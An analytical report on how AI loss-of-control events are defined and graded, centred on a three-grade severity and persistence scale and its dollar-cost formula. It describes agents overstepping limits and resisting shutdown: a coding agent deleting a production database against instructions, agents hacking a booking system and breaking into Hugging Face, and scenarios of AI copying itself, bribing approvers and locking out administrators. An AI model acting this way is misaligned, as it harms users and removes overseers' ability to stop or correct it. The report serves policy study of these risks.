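# Degrees of loss of control over AI: how events are graded and how the grade guides the response

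## What loss of control over AI means and why it is graded

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) broadly means that people cannot direct, change or stop an AI system. The worry predates the technology. Alan Turing mentioned it once, citing Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, in a piece published after his death, according to a footnote in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). Its use as a policy term is recent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works on the implications of future AI and found that most never used the phrase. By then, California's Senate Bill 53 had included loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced systems should report, and the European Union and two US senators had written their own definitions.

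Those definitions differ, in large part over how much has to go wrong, and for how long, before something counts as loss of control. Some researchers think there is a single threshold that humanity either crosses or does not, while others have started to build scales.

### One phrase for very different events

In 2025 an AI coding agent wiped an entire production database (the live data that a business runs on) despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Stix and colleagues point out that regaining control of the agent was simple. A far more severe loss of control would involve an AI system that nobody could ever stop again. No such system exists. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, presents such scenarios as hypothetical, and adds that some experts consider outcomes as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity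 credible.

People use "loss of control" both for incidents that are later stopped and for humans permanently losing power to AI. In a talk in November 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell spoke of "significant loss of control events" that had already happened, meaning incidents that the companies involved had since stopped. In the same talk, as the Hindustan Times reported, he asked how humans could "retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves". *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) is a study of how outsiders might detect loss of control from public sources. It states that nobody has confirmed a real-world incident, but it also praises a British monitoring project, the Loss of Control Observatory, for documenting hundreds. Both statements can be true, since the observatory collects reports of scheming, deception and similar behaviour,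 while the study's detection methods are for AI systems operating outside human control. But a reader who asks how often loss of control has happened could find either hundreds of incidents or no confirmed ones.

Older industries offer little help in defining loss of control. Stix and colleagues found that the term's meaning varies just as widely within single sectors of other safety-critical fields. In the nuclear industry, for example, it can mean the runaway chain reaction at Chernobyl or the misplacing of a licensed radioactive source.

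### What the main definitions cover

Four texts matter most for classifying an event. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, under the EU's AI Act, lists loss of control among the systemic risks that developers must assess and mitigate. The *International AI Safety Report* is widely influential but not legally binding, and its definition of loss of control changed between the first edition and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025, which would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss-of-control scenarios are. On 21 September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts, released its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief is about a breach that summer in which agents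 being tested at OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The panel's definition also appears in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

| Text | Core wording | Does the wiped database count? | Does the wording exclude recovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Probably | No |
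| *International AI Safety Report*, first edition | "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control" | No | Nearly: no clear path back |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible" | No | No, but recovery must be extremely costly |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", among seven alternatives | Yes | No |
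| UN panel's brief | "humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system" | Arguably | No |

The EU Code probably counts the deletion as loss of control. Stix and colleagues argue that a user cannot "reliably direct" an agent that ignores instructions, and that on this wording loss of control already happens today, even when a model merely cheats to get a high score on a test. They are right if the "or" in the Code's definition means that losing any one of the three abilities is enough. If a person has to lose all three, the deletion does not count, because the user could still shut the agent down. The Code also lists where such risks may come from. The list, which Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) quote in full in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, includes self-replication, deception, resistance to goal modification and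 power-seeking, which sound more serious than a botched coding job. But it also includes plain misalignment with human intent, and "reliably" sets a demanding standard, so the wider reading seems better.

The change in the *International AI Safety Report*'s wording is small but matters a good deal. Stix and colleagues had complained that "no clear path" left open whether an event would count as loss of control if recovery were very difficult and expensive. Under the 2026 wording, it does. The deletion meets neither version of the definition. The 2026 edition's judgement that current systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks" also reflects how narrow the definition is. Under the senators' definition, that judgement would have been false when the report was published.

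The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario very broadly. It lists seven alternatives, any one of which is enough, including departing from operators' rules, exceeding the intended scope, pursuing unintended goals and subverting shutdown mechanisms. Only the last alternative, which covers AI that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner", mentions harm to humanity. Under a literal reading, an agent that contradicts a trivial instruction and hurts nobody has produced a loss-of-control scenario.

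It is harder to tell whether the UN panel would count the deletion as loss of control. The phrase "reliably direct" supports the same answer as in the EU Code. But in a passage that Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes, the brief distinguishes systems that err because they lack knowledge or misread a request from capable systems whose actions work together towards a goal that conflicts with the user's. Greater competence tends to fix the first kind of error but can make a conflicting goal more dangerous. The panel's experts would therefore explain the deletion very differently depending on whether the coding agent made a mistake or pursued a goal of its own, although their one-sentence definition does not include this distinction. They also decline to predict "severe loss of control", and the word "severe" implies that loss of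 control can be milder.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticizes the literature for describing how people might lose control, and what would follow, without defining control.

### Active and passive loss

Most of the wordings above suggest active loss of control, in which the AI system behaves in ways that undermine people's control over it, for instance by hiding what it does or disabling a monitor. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers both, and also mentions that humans might deliberately release highly agentic systems, in which case there would be no human control for the AI to undermine.

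Passive loss of control can start when AI agents prove useful. Bollinger and colleagues describe how oversight weakens as operators check the agents' output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. The AI doesn't have to evade oversight for this to happen. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, enough disruption can also make people lose control without any AI gaining it.

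This is a problem for definitions based on what people can and cannot do. Managers who stop reading an agent's logs do not immediately lose the ability to read them. A year later they may have lost it because nobody left understands the logs, or they may be unable to switch the agent off because the business can no longer run without it. It is hard to say when unused control becomes lost control, and people using a definition based on ability will tend to recognize the loss late.

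Loss of control can also be classified by speed. Barrett and colleagues distinguish decisive loss, an open and quick takeover, from accumulative loss, in which threats and weaknesses build up until some trigger causes the system to fail. Passive loss will usually be slow, but an AI system could also undermine its overseers gradually. Neither the speed of a loss nor whether it is passive determines how severe it is. For example, a team that stops supervising a scheduling agent has passively lost control only of a calendar.

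### The case for a single threshold

Instead of using a scale, one can treat loss of control as a threshold that is either crossed or not. Russell's question about retaining power "forever" fits this view, since people either keep it or do not. Several definitions also fit. The Gladstone Action Plan of 2024 describes an AI so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact", and a statement from the 2025 International Dialogues on AI Safety in Shanghai ties the term to "catastrophic and existential risks".

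The best reason for a threshold is that some losses cannot be undone. Ordinary safety work relies on learning from accidents. After a plane crash, investigators find the cause and engineers make the next plane safer. This works only if people can still investigate and make changes afterwards. If people permanently lose the ability to stop an AI system, they get no second attempt, so it would be strange to grade that loss on the same scale as a deleted database, only as more severe.

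A threshold also keeps people from ignoring the term "loss of control", as they would if it covered every disobedient agent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a paper on how to respond to loss of control emergencies, adopts the 2026 report's definition because it limits the term to catastrophic and existential risk. The paper argues that other scenarios are concerning but "merit different treatment and urgency".

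Both arguments are good reasons to draw a line at catastrophe or at irreversibility, but they don't rule out other lines. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* itself draws a line between "extremely costly" and "impossible" recovery, and its whole framework rests on that difference. A scale with a distinct top step keeps the threshold at catastrophe or irreversibility and adds lower steps.

### Why one label is not enough

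The value of grading is clearest with false alarms. Stix and colleagues worry about "crying wolf": if officials hear the alarm for events far less serious than the catastrophe they have in mind, they may come to see the catastrophe itself as remote and speculative. Many incidents could prompt such alarms. An Australian man reportedly asked an agent to get him into a full Pilates class, and the agent hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's reservation. Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is 'rogue AI' really here?* describes this incident alongside the break-in at Hugging Face. It quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who warns against taking every such incident as evidence of "rogue AI". His warning is useful even to people who don't share his doubts about the larger danger. Both cases involved agents that went further than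 anyone had asked, but a yes-or-no label can't show that the Hugging Face break-in was much worse.

A narrower definition of loss of control avoids the false alarms but misses warnings. Under a strict definition, an event counts only once nobody can do much about it. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a routine bug to fix. It chose to delete and rebuild the production environment as the most efficient fix, causing a 13-hour outage. Nobody permanently lost control, but Bollinger and colleagues cite the case as an example of a gap in monitoring through which loss of control could emerge. A responder who files it under "not loss of control" loses evidence about how such failures begin.

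People can also read too much into small events. The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* notes that people first described this behaviour as agents finding ways round safeguards and now cite it as evidence that AI may become difficult to control, and asks how far the incidents support that stronger claim. Grading helps because the person assigning the grade must state separately what an event did and what it might foreshadow, but the grade cannot determine what the event might foreshadow. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI stresses that stopping the Hugging Face incident does not guarantee that people will keep control of more capable agents, and a modest grade for harm done would not guarantee it either.

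Grading also helps people handle the volume of reports. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which runs the observatory, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, up from an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March, according to the Hindustan Times. Without an agreed scale, anyone who has to sort that many reports will put first whichever ones attract the most attention. The scale that Stix and colleagues propose has three steps: Deviation, Bounded loss of control and Strict loss of control. A good part of its purpose is to help governments decide which risks to work on first.

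### The basic terms

A *grade* is a step on a scale of how serious a loss of control is. A *phase* is a period within an event, such as the hours before anyone notices or the days of containment. An event can move from one phase to another without changing grade. The database deletion, for example, was minor both before anyone knew about it and after everyone did. Grades and phases are easy to confuse because serious events often get worse as they go on.

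*Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. Barrett and colleagues report the view that losing control over an AI is a psychological harm in itself, whatever comes of it. A scale that measures damage to lives and property will give that kind of harm little weight.

*Persistence* is how hard the harm is to interrupt. It includes both the difficulty of preventing the AI system from taking further harmful actions and the difficulty of halting the process it has already started. *Containment* means doing both. For example, if an agent has released malicious software that keeps spreading between machines after the agent is switched off, containment requires stopping the software as well.

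Interrupting an event does not require repairing its damage. Stix and colleagues compare interruption to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, without standing the fallen ones back up. So if a company never got its deleted data back, the persistence of the event would still be low, because the damage had stopped growing. Conversely, a program that copied itself from computer to computer and that no one could remove, but that only wasted a little electricity, would be extremely persistent and not at all severe. The phrase "no clear path to regaining control" describes persistence alone, so the first *International AI Safety Report* could use it and immediately add that such scenarios "vary in their severity".

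## How the three-grade scale was built and how it scores a scenario

The three grades came from a literature review. Stix and colleagues wanted to know what AI researchers have in mind when they describe a loss of control in detail. They collected scenarios, estimated the dollar cost of each, and plotted the results on a graph of severity against persistence. Then they looked for sensible places to divide the graph.

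### From 130 works to 12 scenarios

The 130 works came from universities, think tanks and government agencies. The authors chose most of them because they discuss what future progress in AI could lead to, and added some they found while reading the others. They then applied three filters.

To be included, a work had to contain a scenario, meaning a passage that explains how an outcome comes about. Stories counted, as did abstract arguments with enough causal detail. Leonard Dung's 2025 paper on human disempowerment was included for its five-premise argument that AI will probably lead to human extinction by 2100.

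The scenario also had to concern loss of control. Most of the works never used the phrase, so the authors checked each scenario against four definitions, from the EU Code of Practice, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the first *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus. A scenario qualified if it met at least one, and 40 did. The bill's definition sets such a low threshold that this filter should have let through any small events in the works.

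Finally, the outcome had to be concrete enough for the authors to estimate its cost, and only 12 of the 40 were. Some of the others were so uncertain that a single figure would have meant little. The authors also excluded human disempowerment, in which people permanently lose the ability to determine their own future, because it is so uncertain. They kept Dung's argument because he considers extinction the most likely form of disempowerment. Slow disempowerment is close to the passive loss of control described earlier, so the authors never tested the scale on the main examples of that kind of loss.

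The 12 scenarios come from only eight works. Half come from two of these, a 2023 taxonomy of society-wide AI risks by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell and a 2025 blog post by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux called *Not Just Superintelligence*. The outcome is human extinction in four scenarios, an engineered pandemic in two and a disruption of critical infrastructure in two. The other four outcomes are a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic collapse and a case of mass manipulation.

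For half of the 12 scenarios, the authors found an existing estimate for the same event or a very similar one. For the other half they made a rough calculation, sometimes adding assumptions until the scenario resembled an event whose cost economists had already estimated. The authors assumed, for example, that a scenario by Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen, in which an AI helps terrorist groups release biological weapons around the world, would cause a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19. They then averaged two estimates of what COVID-19 cost, $13.8 trillion and $15 trillion, to get $14.4 trillion.

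In other cases they calculated the figure from several estimates. One of Kalra and Boudreaux's scenarios has AI systems running the electricity grid and imposing longer and longer blackouts. The authors assumed that between 5 and 15 percent of electricity demand in the EU and the US goes unmet for three months. The low end is about 82 million megawatt-hours, and if each is worth $10,000 to the customers who go without it, the loss is $0.82 trillion. The high end is 246 million megawatt-hours at $15,000 each, or $3.69 trillion. The midpoint is $2.26 trillion. The scenario gives neither the share of demand nor the length of the shortage, so both are guesses, though the authors call them conservative.

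### Why money stands in for severity and persistence

Severity and persistence are hard to measure directly in a scenario, so Stix and colleagues use estimated economic cost for both. For severity, they reason that a disaster costs more when it harms more people and harms them more seriously. They cite research on power cuts, pandemics, wars and hurricanes in which the dollar cost rises with the size of the event.

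The reasoning for persistence is that when people struggle to interrupt an event, because they lack technical knowledge or resources or fail to coordinate, it lasts longer and keeps doing damage. The evidence comes from blackouts, heatwaves, recessions and banking crises, which tend to do more damage the longer they go on.

The argument for severity is decent, but the one for persistence has a gap. Research of this kind compares long and short events of a single type. A three-day blackout costs more than a three-hour one, but that doesn't mean a costly event is harder to stop than a less costly event of a different type. An earthquake can do enormous damage in under a minute, while the self-copying program from the previous section would be extremely persistent and do almost no damage.

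### The formula

The scenarios differ in cost by a factor of more than 100,000, so on an ordinary graph the cheaper ones would all sit on top of each other at zero. The authors use a logarithmic scale instead. They set 0 at $1 and 100 at $550 trillion, roughly their estimate of the cost of human extinction, and calculate:

score = 100 × log10(cost in dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

The base-10 logarithm of a power of ten is its number of zeros, so it is 6 for $1 million and 9 for $1 billion. For $550 trillion it is 14.74. An event that costs $1.4 billion scores 62, which is the logarithm of 1.4 billion (9.146) divided by 14.74 and multiplied by 100.

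| Cost | Logarithm | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 6.00 | 41 |
| $100 million | 8.00 | 54 |
| $1.4 billion | 9.15 | 62 |
| $624 billion | 11.80 | 80 |
| $550 trillion | 14.74 | 100 |

(The top of the authors' graph reads $555 trillion instead of $550 trillion. This changes scores by about 0.03 of a point at most.)

Each doubling of cost adds about 2 points anywhere on the scale, because the logarithm of 2 is 0.301 and 0.301 divided by 14.74 is about 2 percent. A tenfold increase adds nearly 7 points. An event that scores 80 costs about 900 times as much as one that scores 60, although its score is only a third higher. The halfway mark of 50 corresponds to only about $23 million.

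An event's position on the scale also depends on where the zero is. If zero were $1 million instead of $1, the $1.4 billion border would have a score of 36 instead of 62, and the same events would look much less central. The paper correctly calls its units arbitrary, and moving the zero wouldn't change any event's grade. But a score of 62 has no meaning without the dollar figure behind it, so anyone who reports a grade should report the dollars too.

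### Where the two borders come from

The lower border comes from US homeland security planning. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), working with other federal agencies and the intelligence community, listed natural hazards, technological accidents and deliberate attacks that could be serious enough to count as national-level events. DHS's *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2011) explains that expert judgement and available data informed the thresholds. The threshold was an economic loss for some events and a number of deaths, injuries or illnesses for others.

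The economic thresholds varied by type of event. Earthquakes, floods, hurricanes, wildfires and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure counted once direct losses passed $100 million. For cyberattacks on data, the threshold was $1 billion. A working draft of the *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015) describes such an attack as one that "seriously compromises the integrity or availability of data" and causes at least that much in losses. Stix and colleagues took the highest threshold, $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation to about $1.4 billion. They use this as the national risk threshold and grade events below it as Deviation.

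They call the threshold principled because it excludes events where harm is limited and containment is easy. The claim about harm is fair, but the threshold is an amount of economic loss, which doesn't measure how easy an event is to contain. A loss of $500 million falls below it whether the event took an hour or a year to stop.

The upper border is existential catastrophe, which means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The authors found no numerical definition in the literature and say the line on their graph is only illustrative. They put the cost of extinction at $543.5 trillion, the average of two figures. One is a $600 trillion estimate from Richard Posner's 2004 book *Catastrophe*, based on a value of $50,000 per human life. The other is the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, all of which would be lost if nobody were left to own it.

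These figures are too rough to rely on heavily. At $50,000 a life, $600 trillion implies 12 billion lives, but the authors use a world population of 8 billion when they price a pandemic. They take the pandemic scenario from a 2025 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in which an AI secretly prepares and releases a lethal virus. They assume that the virus kills between 25 and 35 percent of humanity and put the loss at $120 trillion, which scores 96. The death of well over two billion people therefore scores only about 4 points lower than the death of everyone. Valuing each life at $500,000 would raise the pandemic's loss to $1,200 trillion, twice what the scale allows for extinction.

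None of this affects the grades, because the authors decide what is Strict by judging whether the harm is permanent and reaches all of humanity. They attached a dollar figure to this upper border afterwards. Only the lower border is defined by a sum of money that someone could in principle measure.

### Where the 12 scenarios fell

Eight scenarios fell in Bounded loss of control, four in Strict loss of control, and none in Deviation. The four in Strict loss of control were all extinctions. The scores below come from putting the authors' cost estimates into their formula.

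| Scenario | Type of outcome | Estimated cost | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI copies itself, steals billions and bribes people to approve its code | Cybersecurity incident | $3 billion | 64 | Bounded |
| AI email assistant makes a population anxious and distrustful | Manipulation | $6.32 billion | 66 | Bounded |
| AI systems running the grid impose blackouts | Infrastructure | $2.26 trillion | 84 | Bounded |
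| AI misreads Chinese manoeuvres and sets off an escalating conflict | War | $5.5 trillion | 86 | Bounded |
| CyberChain Reaction | Infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| AI helps terrorist groups release biological weapons | Pandemic | $14.4 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| People shut down an automated "production web" on which the economy depends | Economic disruption | $16.7 trillion | 90 | Bounded |
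| AI secretly prepares and releases a lethal virus | Pandemic | $120 trillion | 96 | Bounded |
| Four separate scenarios of human extinction | Extinction | $543.5 trillion each | 100 | Strict |

Bounded loss of control includes both a large theft and the death of a third of humanity, and its upper cost limit is almost 400,000 times its lower one. The authors expect further research to divide it into finer grades. Until then, an official can learn from a "Bounded" grade that an event is a national problem and that people can eventually contain it, but very little about how bad it is.

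The share of scenarios in Strict may also be too high. The authors acknowledge that the harm from extinction is unusually easy to calculate, since everyone dies and no further detail is needed. A vague scenario could therefore pass the concreteness filter if it ended in extinction but fail if it left survivors.

### A worked case: CyberChain Reaction

In Kalra and Boudreaux's "CyberChain Reaction", organisations rapidly adopt an AI for security, and incidents drop dramatically. By 2027 it runs across many sectors. In 2028 it starts pushing for "perfect security". It floods human teams with alerts, acts without waiting for them, and locks administrators out because it treats their delays as a risk. Government, banking, healthcare and transport all suffer. When people try to shut the AI down, it treats the attempts as threats and takes away more of their access. Operations at hospitals and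 ports slow drastically. People eventually take systems offline, but copies of the AI remain in backups and in firmware (the basic software built into hardware), so removing it takes a long time, and the United States has to ask for foreign aid.

The scenario meets both definitions that Stix and colleagues consider most important. Administrators are locked out of their own systems and cannot reliably direct the AI, which meets the EU Code's definition. For a time, the AI also operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain control, which meets the definition in the first *International AI Safety Report*.

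To price it, the authors assumed that the disruption stays within the United States and compared it to a severe hurricane, since hurricanes also close ports, cut off power and disrupt hospitals. They used two storms:

- Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017 and did about $90 billion of damage, equal to 87 percent of the island's annual output. The same share of US output, $29.18 trillion, comes to $25.4 trillion.
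- Hurricane Sandy struck New York and New Jersey in 2012 and affected 22 million people. If it had hit the whole country equally hard, the authors estimate, it would have cost $1.28 trillion.

The average is $13.3 trillion. Its logarithm is 13.12, which gives a score of 89, far above the lower border. The scenario is Bounded rather than Strict because people eventually regain control, though slowly and at great cost.

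The hurricane comparison is loose. A storm destroys buildings and power lines that an overzealous security program would leave standing, so Maria's damage bill probably includes many losses that wouldn't occur in the scenario. The two estimates also differ by a factor of 20. The paper's graph shows uncertainty with 50 percent confidence intervals, and when there are only two estimates, its method sets the interval exactly from one to the other. For CyberChain Reaction, that means a 50 percent chance that the true figure lies outside the range of $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion.

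Yet the low and high estimates, which score 82 and 91, both fall well within the Bounded grade. The scenario would be graded Deviation only if the average were too high by a factor of about 9,500. The width of the middle grade makes it uninformative, as noted above, but also lets people assign it from very rough estimates.

### One number on two axes

The graph uses the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so each scenario gets identical scores on both axes and all 12 lie on a single diagonal line. The graph therefore can't show whether severe events also tend to be persistent. For the same reason, the corners for events that are severe but easy to stop, or trivial but impossible to stop, are empty. Real events could well belong there, and they are hard to grade.

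The two lowest-cost scenarios in the table show how much this matters. In the theft scenario, from a 2022 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, an AI hacks into other computers to run illicit copies of itself, steals billions, and pays people to approve whatever code it submits. Anyone who tries to stop it finds their bank account empty. Stopping this AI would be very difficult. In the manipulation scenario, from Critch and Russell, an email assistant gradually makes people more anxious about writing to each other and quicker to take offence. It takes years for everyone to notice, but nothing in the story suggests that the assistant would resist being changed. On the graph, the email assistant scores higher for persistence (66) than the self-copying AI (64), because its score is based on medical costs and the other AI's is based on the money stolen.

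The dollar figures don't always measure the same thing, either. The $3 billion in the theft scenario is the harm the AI does. The $16.7 trillion in the production-web scenario is mostly the cost of stopping the AI, because people shut down a system that the economy has come to depend on. That figure is based on a repeat of the first three years of the Great Depression. Someone who wanted to score severity and persistence separately could use the damage done for severity and the cost of containment for persistence.

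Stix and colleagues acknowledge the shortcut, explaining that the scenarios contain too little information about persistence to score it separately. They regard the two measures as "quasi-equivalent" for the cases on their graph, though not for every case. This defence is reasonable for the catastrophes in the middle of the table, because an AI that people could easily switch off would not have done trillions of dollars of damage. It works less well for the two scenarios with the least damage, which are the nearest to the border.

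In practice, the authors judge persistence without relying on the graph. They graded CyberChain Reaction by reading the story and asking whether people regain control. Anyone using the scale should likewise estimate the cost and separately judge how hard it was to stop the AI system and the process it started. The authors also suggest measuring severity by something other than money, such as wellbeing or the damage to each affected person's health, rated between 0 and 1. Both alternatives would take considerable work to adapt to AI, and they still wouldn't measure persistence.

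### Why the missing small events prove little

Stix and colleagues infer from the empty Deviation region that loss of control excludes events below the national risk threshold, and therefore everything AI systems had done by the time of writing in 2025. Oddly, this means that the lowest of their three degrees of loss of control isn't loss of control. In the rest of their report, they use the term only for Bounded and Strict events. Their examples of Deviation are the deleted production database and a purchase that OpenAI's agent Operator made without the user's consent after being told only to find the cheapest option.

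The inference is weak because the sample came from a search of works about the implications of future AI. People who write about that subject describe the pandemics and wars that worry them, and rarely write detailed scenarios about a deleted database. A search of incident databases or engineers' post-mortems would have produced many small events and few extinctions. The sample also doesn't show how researchers use the phrase "loss of control", because most of the scenarios got that label from the paper, not from their original writers.

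The need for a price probably adds to the bias, though less clearly. Economists have mostly studied large disasters, so most ready-made estimates are for those. But a small event is often easy to cost, because a company can add up its lost sales and its engineers' overtime. The initial choice of works is probably the bigger problem.

The gap between the border and the least costly scenarios is also narrower than the authors describe. They say, when explaining the logarithmic scale, that the plotted scenarios start at $30 billion, about 21 times the national risk threshold. But their appendix puts the theft at $3 billion, only a little more than twice the threshold, and the email assistant at $6.32 billion.

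For the email estimate, the authors simply assumed that the assistant raises the rate of anxiety disorders among US adults by one percentage point. This means 2.74 million more people with a disorder, each with $2,305 a year in extra medical costs. If the rise were a fifth of a point, the cost would be about $1.3 billion, and the literature would contain one Deviation instead of none. The estimate leaves out other countries, later years and all non-medical costs, so the true figure for a one-point rise would be higher.

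A better argument for leaving Deviation out, independent of the graph, comes from the EU Code. The Code classifies loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A deleted database meets neither condition. This suggests that the drafters had something larger in mind, which counts against the wide reading of the Code's definition. But the argument applies only to the Code and can't settle what "loss of control" means elsewhere.

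The authors say some Deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for worse events. If so, anyone who grades an event as a Deviation should still keep the record of how it happened. The formula counts only harm that has already occurred, so it gives no score to dangers such as a state of vulnerability, in which AI systems have enough access and capability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it.

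### How far the lower border could move

Which events count as Deviation depends on the $1.4 billion border, but the same US assessment also includes a much lower threshold of $100 million. Using that threshold unadjusted would lower the border fourteenfold and its score from 62 to 54. Adjusting it for inflation in the same way would put the border at about $140 million, a tenth of the present one.

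The lower figure suits some events better, because the $1 billion threshold was meant for attacks on data. Suppose an AI system disabled a city's water supply and caused $500 million in direct losses. This would be a national-level event under the standard DHS applied to cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. On the Apollo scale it is a Deviation, the same grade as the Operator shopping incident. Stix and colleagues don't explain why the data threshold should also apply to AI systems that damage physical things, though several of their own scenarios involve power stations and ports.

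Deaths are a more serious problem. DHS used deaths, injuries or illnesses as the threshold for some of its events, but the Apollo border is purely economic. At the $50,000 per life that the paper uses for pandemics and extinction, the $1.4 billion border corresponds to 28,000 deaths. An AI system could then kill 20,000 people and, if it did little other damage, the event would still fall within a grade meant for "some harm or inconvenience". This is surely unintended, and the paper never applies that value to small events. But someone grading a fatal incident needs a rule for deaths, and setting a separate threshold for them, as DHS did, seems better than converting lives into dollars.

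The border is also designed around the United States, because most of the scenarios the authors read are set there. That is sensible for a study of those scenarios, but the border makes less sense elsewhere. A loss of $1.4 billion is about 0.005 percent of annual US output but more than 1 percent of the annual output of an economy the size of Puerto Rico's.

Apollo Research never meant the borders between grades to be exact. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), its summary that accompanied the report, calls the taxonomy "approximate rather than numerically sharp" and says that its purpose is to give policymakers a vocabulary. The taxonomy works for that purpose, because nobody needs a precise border to see that a deleted database and a paralysed country are different kinds of problem. But Apollo Research also recommends different legal obligations, standards and operational responses for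 each grade. Once a duty depends on the grade, a company with a $500 million incident will have a strong interest in whether the line is at $100 million or $1.4 billion, and an approximate border lets it dispute its grade.

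## Deciding which grade a hard case belongs to

Severe events are usually hard to stop and minor ones easy, so most grades are obvious. The hard cases are events that are severe but easy to stop, events that are minor but hard to stop, and events still in progress, whose outcome is unknown. Stix and colleagues put research on scenarios where severity and persistence don't match first on their list of open questions. Their definitions still settle many of these cases, provided the grader reads the wording as well as the dollar figure.

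### Cost, ease of stopping, or both

A Deviation does little harm and is easy to stop at little or no cost, while a Bounded event does great damage and is hard to contain. Both definitions consider the harm and the difficulty of stopping the event, but the $1.4 billion threshold between the grades is based only on harm.

The wording of the definitions supports drawing the line by both cost and ease of stopping. An event is a Deviation only if it costs less than the threshold *and* people can easily stop it. Using cost alone is the quickest method, but it ignores half of each definition. Using ease of stopping alone would mean that an accident that destroyed $50 billion of property and then ended by itself was a Deviation, a grade for "some harm or inconvenience".

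Bounded loss of control is the sensible default for an event that fails only one condition, as long as the grader also records which condition it failed. Such an event doesn't fully match the description of Bounded either, but Stix and colleagues put everything between the bottom-left and top-right corners of their graph into that grade, and no other grade short of Strict is available.

To apply the cost condition, the grader adds up the losses and checks deaths against a separate threshold. For the other condition, a workable test is whether the operator could stop the system, and whatever it had started, with controls already in place. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* draws a similar line, without mentioning money, when it uses "sub-LOC" for cases where oversight has weakened but "a straightforward path to regaining full control remains available". Needing routine outside help,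 such as phoning a hosting company to close an account, shouldn't change the answer, but needing the police in nine countries to seize servers on the same morning should.

### A cheap system that nobody can remove

In an invented case, a company loses track of an AI agent, which rents servers from dozens of small hosting firms around the world and pays for them by doing odd jobs online. Whenever a firm closes one of its accounts, the agent starts another copy elsewhere. It sends spam and wastes computing time, and over a year it costs the world $5 million, a score of 45. Hosting firms and police forces try all year to get rid of it and fail.

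A grader who looked only at cost would have to call this case a Deviation, and so not a loss of control at all, because the loss is 280 times smaller than the threshold. But the case is too persistent for that grade, since nobody can stop the agent from acting again or halt the process it has started. The agent would even meet the demanding definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because it operates outside anyone's control and people have found no way to regain control.

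The cost figure is also incomplete, because an agent that nobody can remove keeps costing money, whereas the cost of a deleted database is eventually final. At $5 million a year, the total would take 280 years to reach the $1.4 billion threshold. If the yearly cost doubled each year, the total would pass the threshold in the ninth year. The national risk threshold does not specify a period for counting costs. That matters little for a hurricane, but it matters a great deal when the costs continue indefinitely.

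The agent doesn't belong in Strict loss of control, even if nobody can remove it, because Strict events must also do maximal harm. And "nobody can remove it" will usually mean that removing it would be too expensive. Governments could cut off every hosting firm that the agent might use, but this would cost far more than $5 million. The agent is therefore difficult but possible to contain, at great cost, which is how Stix and colleagues describe the persistence of a Bounded event.

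The agent is therefore Bounded, but only for persistence. Officials should hear "Bounded for persistence, $5 million so far", so they know to keep watching the agent and that they have no emergency yet. If they hear only "Bounded", they may raise the false alarms that grading should prevent, because the same grade covers a spam nuisance and an engineered pandemic.

### Five billion dollars in an hour

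Another invented example reverses the case. An AI system that trades for a large bank breaks through the limits its operators set and spends an hour selling at extremely low prices. The losses come to $5 billion, which gives a score of 66. When an alert reaches the operators, they switch the system off at once, which stops the selling, and nothing further goes wrong.

This event fails the cost condition but passes the other condition, so it is Bounded for severity only. But on Stix and colleagues' graph, it would also rank as more persistent (66) than the agent that a year of effort could not remove (45).

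Persistence measures how hard a system is to stop. The trading system ran for an hour only because nobody noticed, so the hour doesn't count as persistence. Slow detection is still a serious failing and should be recorded separately.

The test covers whether the operators can stop the process the AI started, as well as whether they can switch off the AI. Suppose the sales set off a panic and other investors kept selling for weeks after the operators had switched the system off. The operators would have stopped the AI but not the process it started, and the event would be Bounded on both counts.

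The original version should get a grade, though some people will call it just an expensive accident because the operators could have stopped the system at any moment. Operators could also have stopped the coding agent that deleted the production database, and Stix and colleagues graded that event. If an agent that ignores instructions and does little damage gets a grade, one that ignores them and loses $5 billion should too.

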